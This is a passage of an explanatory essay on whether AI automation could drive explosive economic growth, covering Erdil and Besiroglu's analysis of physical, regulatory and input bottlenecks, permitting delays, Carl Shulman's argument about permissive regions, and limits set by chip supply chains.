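*Explosive growth from AI automation* covers nine objections to growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think fundamental physical limits are "very unlikely" to prevent it. They estimate that people could increase energy use about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold. A 100-fold expansion would take almost 18 years at 30% growth a year, which leaves plenty of time for explosive growth as they define it. The same expansion would take about 20 weeks if the economy doubled every three weeks, so their conclusion gives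 little support to the idea that such doublings could continue for long.

They are less confident about regulation and about inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land, energy and capital. They judge each "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth but list both as open questions. For the inputs, they note that growth has become roughly 30 times faster since the start of farming, and that one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule applied to that record gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster again. They think the real chance is well below 40%, because *β* would have to fall below 0.68, much lower than existing evidence suggests. Even with such a bottleneck, AI workers could also multiply fast enough to produce explosive growth for some time.

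Several obstacles that are each unlikely can add up to a large risk. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all jobs. They don't appear to have published new odds since, but their later work doesn't suggest they have become more sceptical. Both helped develop the GATE model, and in 2025 they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

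Other researchers expect institutions to matter more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its abilities on tasks with answers that a computer can check and its abilities on more open-ended work.

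The argument that institutions slow the adoption of AI fits existing companies well. A hospital or car maker has to change its contracts, safety rules and management before it can use AI widely, and its staff may resist. A new company that used only machines would have far less to reorganise, and if it could grow by reinvesting its own output, it wouldn't have to wait for older firms to change. It would still need land, permits and suppliers, so it could avoid only some of the delays.

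Local opposition could be one of the strongest limits on growth. Some American counties have banned large solar farms or put new data centres on hold. An automated builder could apply for permits before committing any steel or machinery, so slow permitting would be manageable if the economy doubled every year. But if it doubled every three weeks and permits took a year, builders would have to apply for about 170,000 times as much construction as they were doing when they applied.

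Carl Shulman replies that fast growth doesn't need permission everywhere, because some places would allow fast construction and soon outgrow the rest. A region with 1% of the world's industry that doubled every year would overtake all the others combined in less than seven years if their industry didn't grow. Its success would also put pressure on them to relax their own rules.

Erdil and Besiroglu find some historical support for this view. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning people from exporting machinery and skilled workers from emigrating. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Because AI would also bring wealth and military power, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without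 stopping it.

But a region that grew alone would have to make or import everything it needed. Few places have good sunlight, ores, ports and a full range of industries, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. Other countries could refuse to sell these chips and machines, which are much harder to smuggle than the plans for a spinning machine. Local bans are therefore unlikely to stop growth if a large country such as China or the United States welcomes it, but a small country that depended on imports could grow slowly even if its building laws were very permissive.
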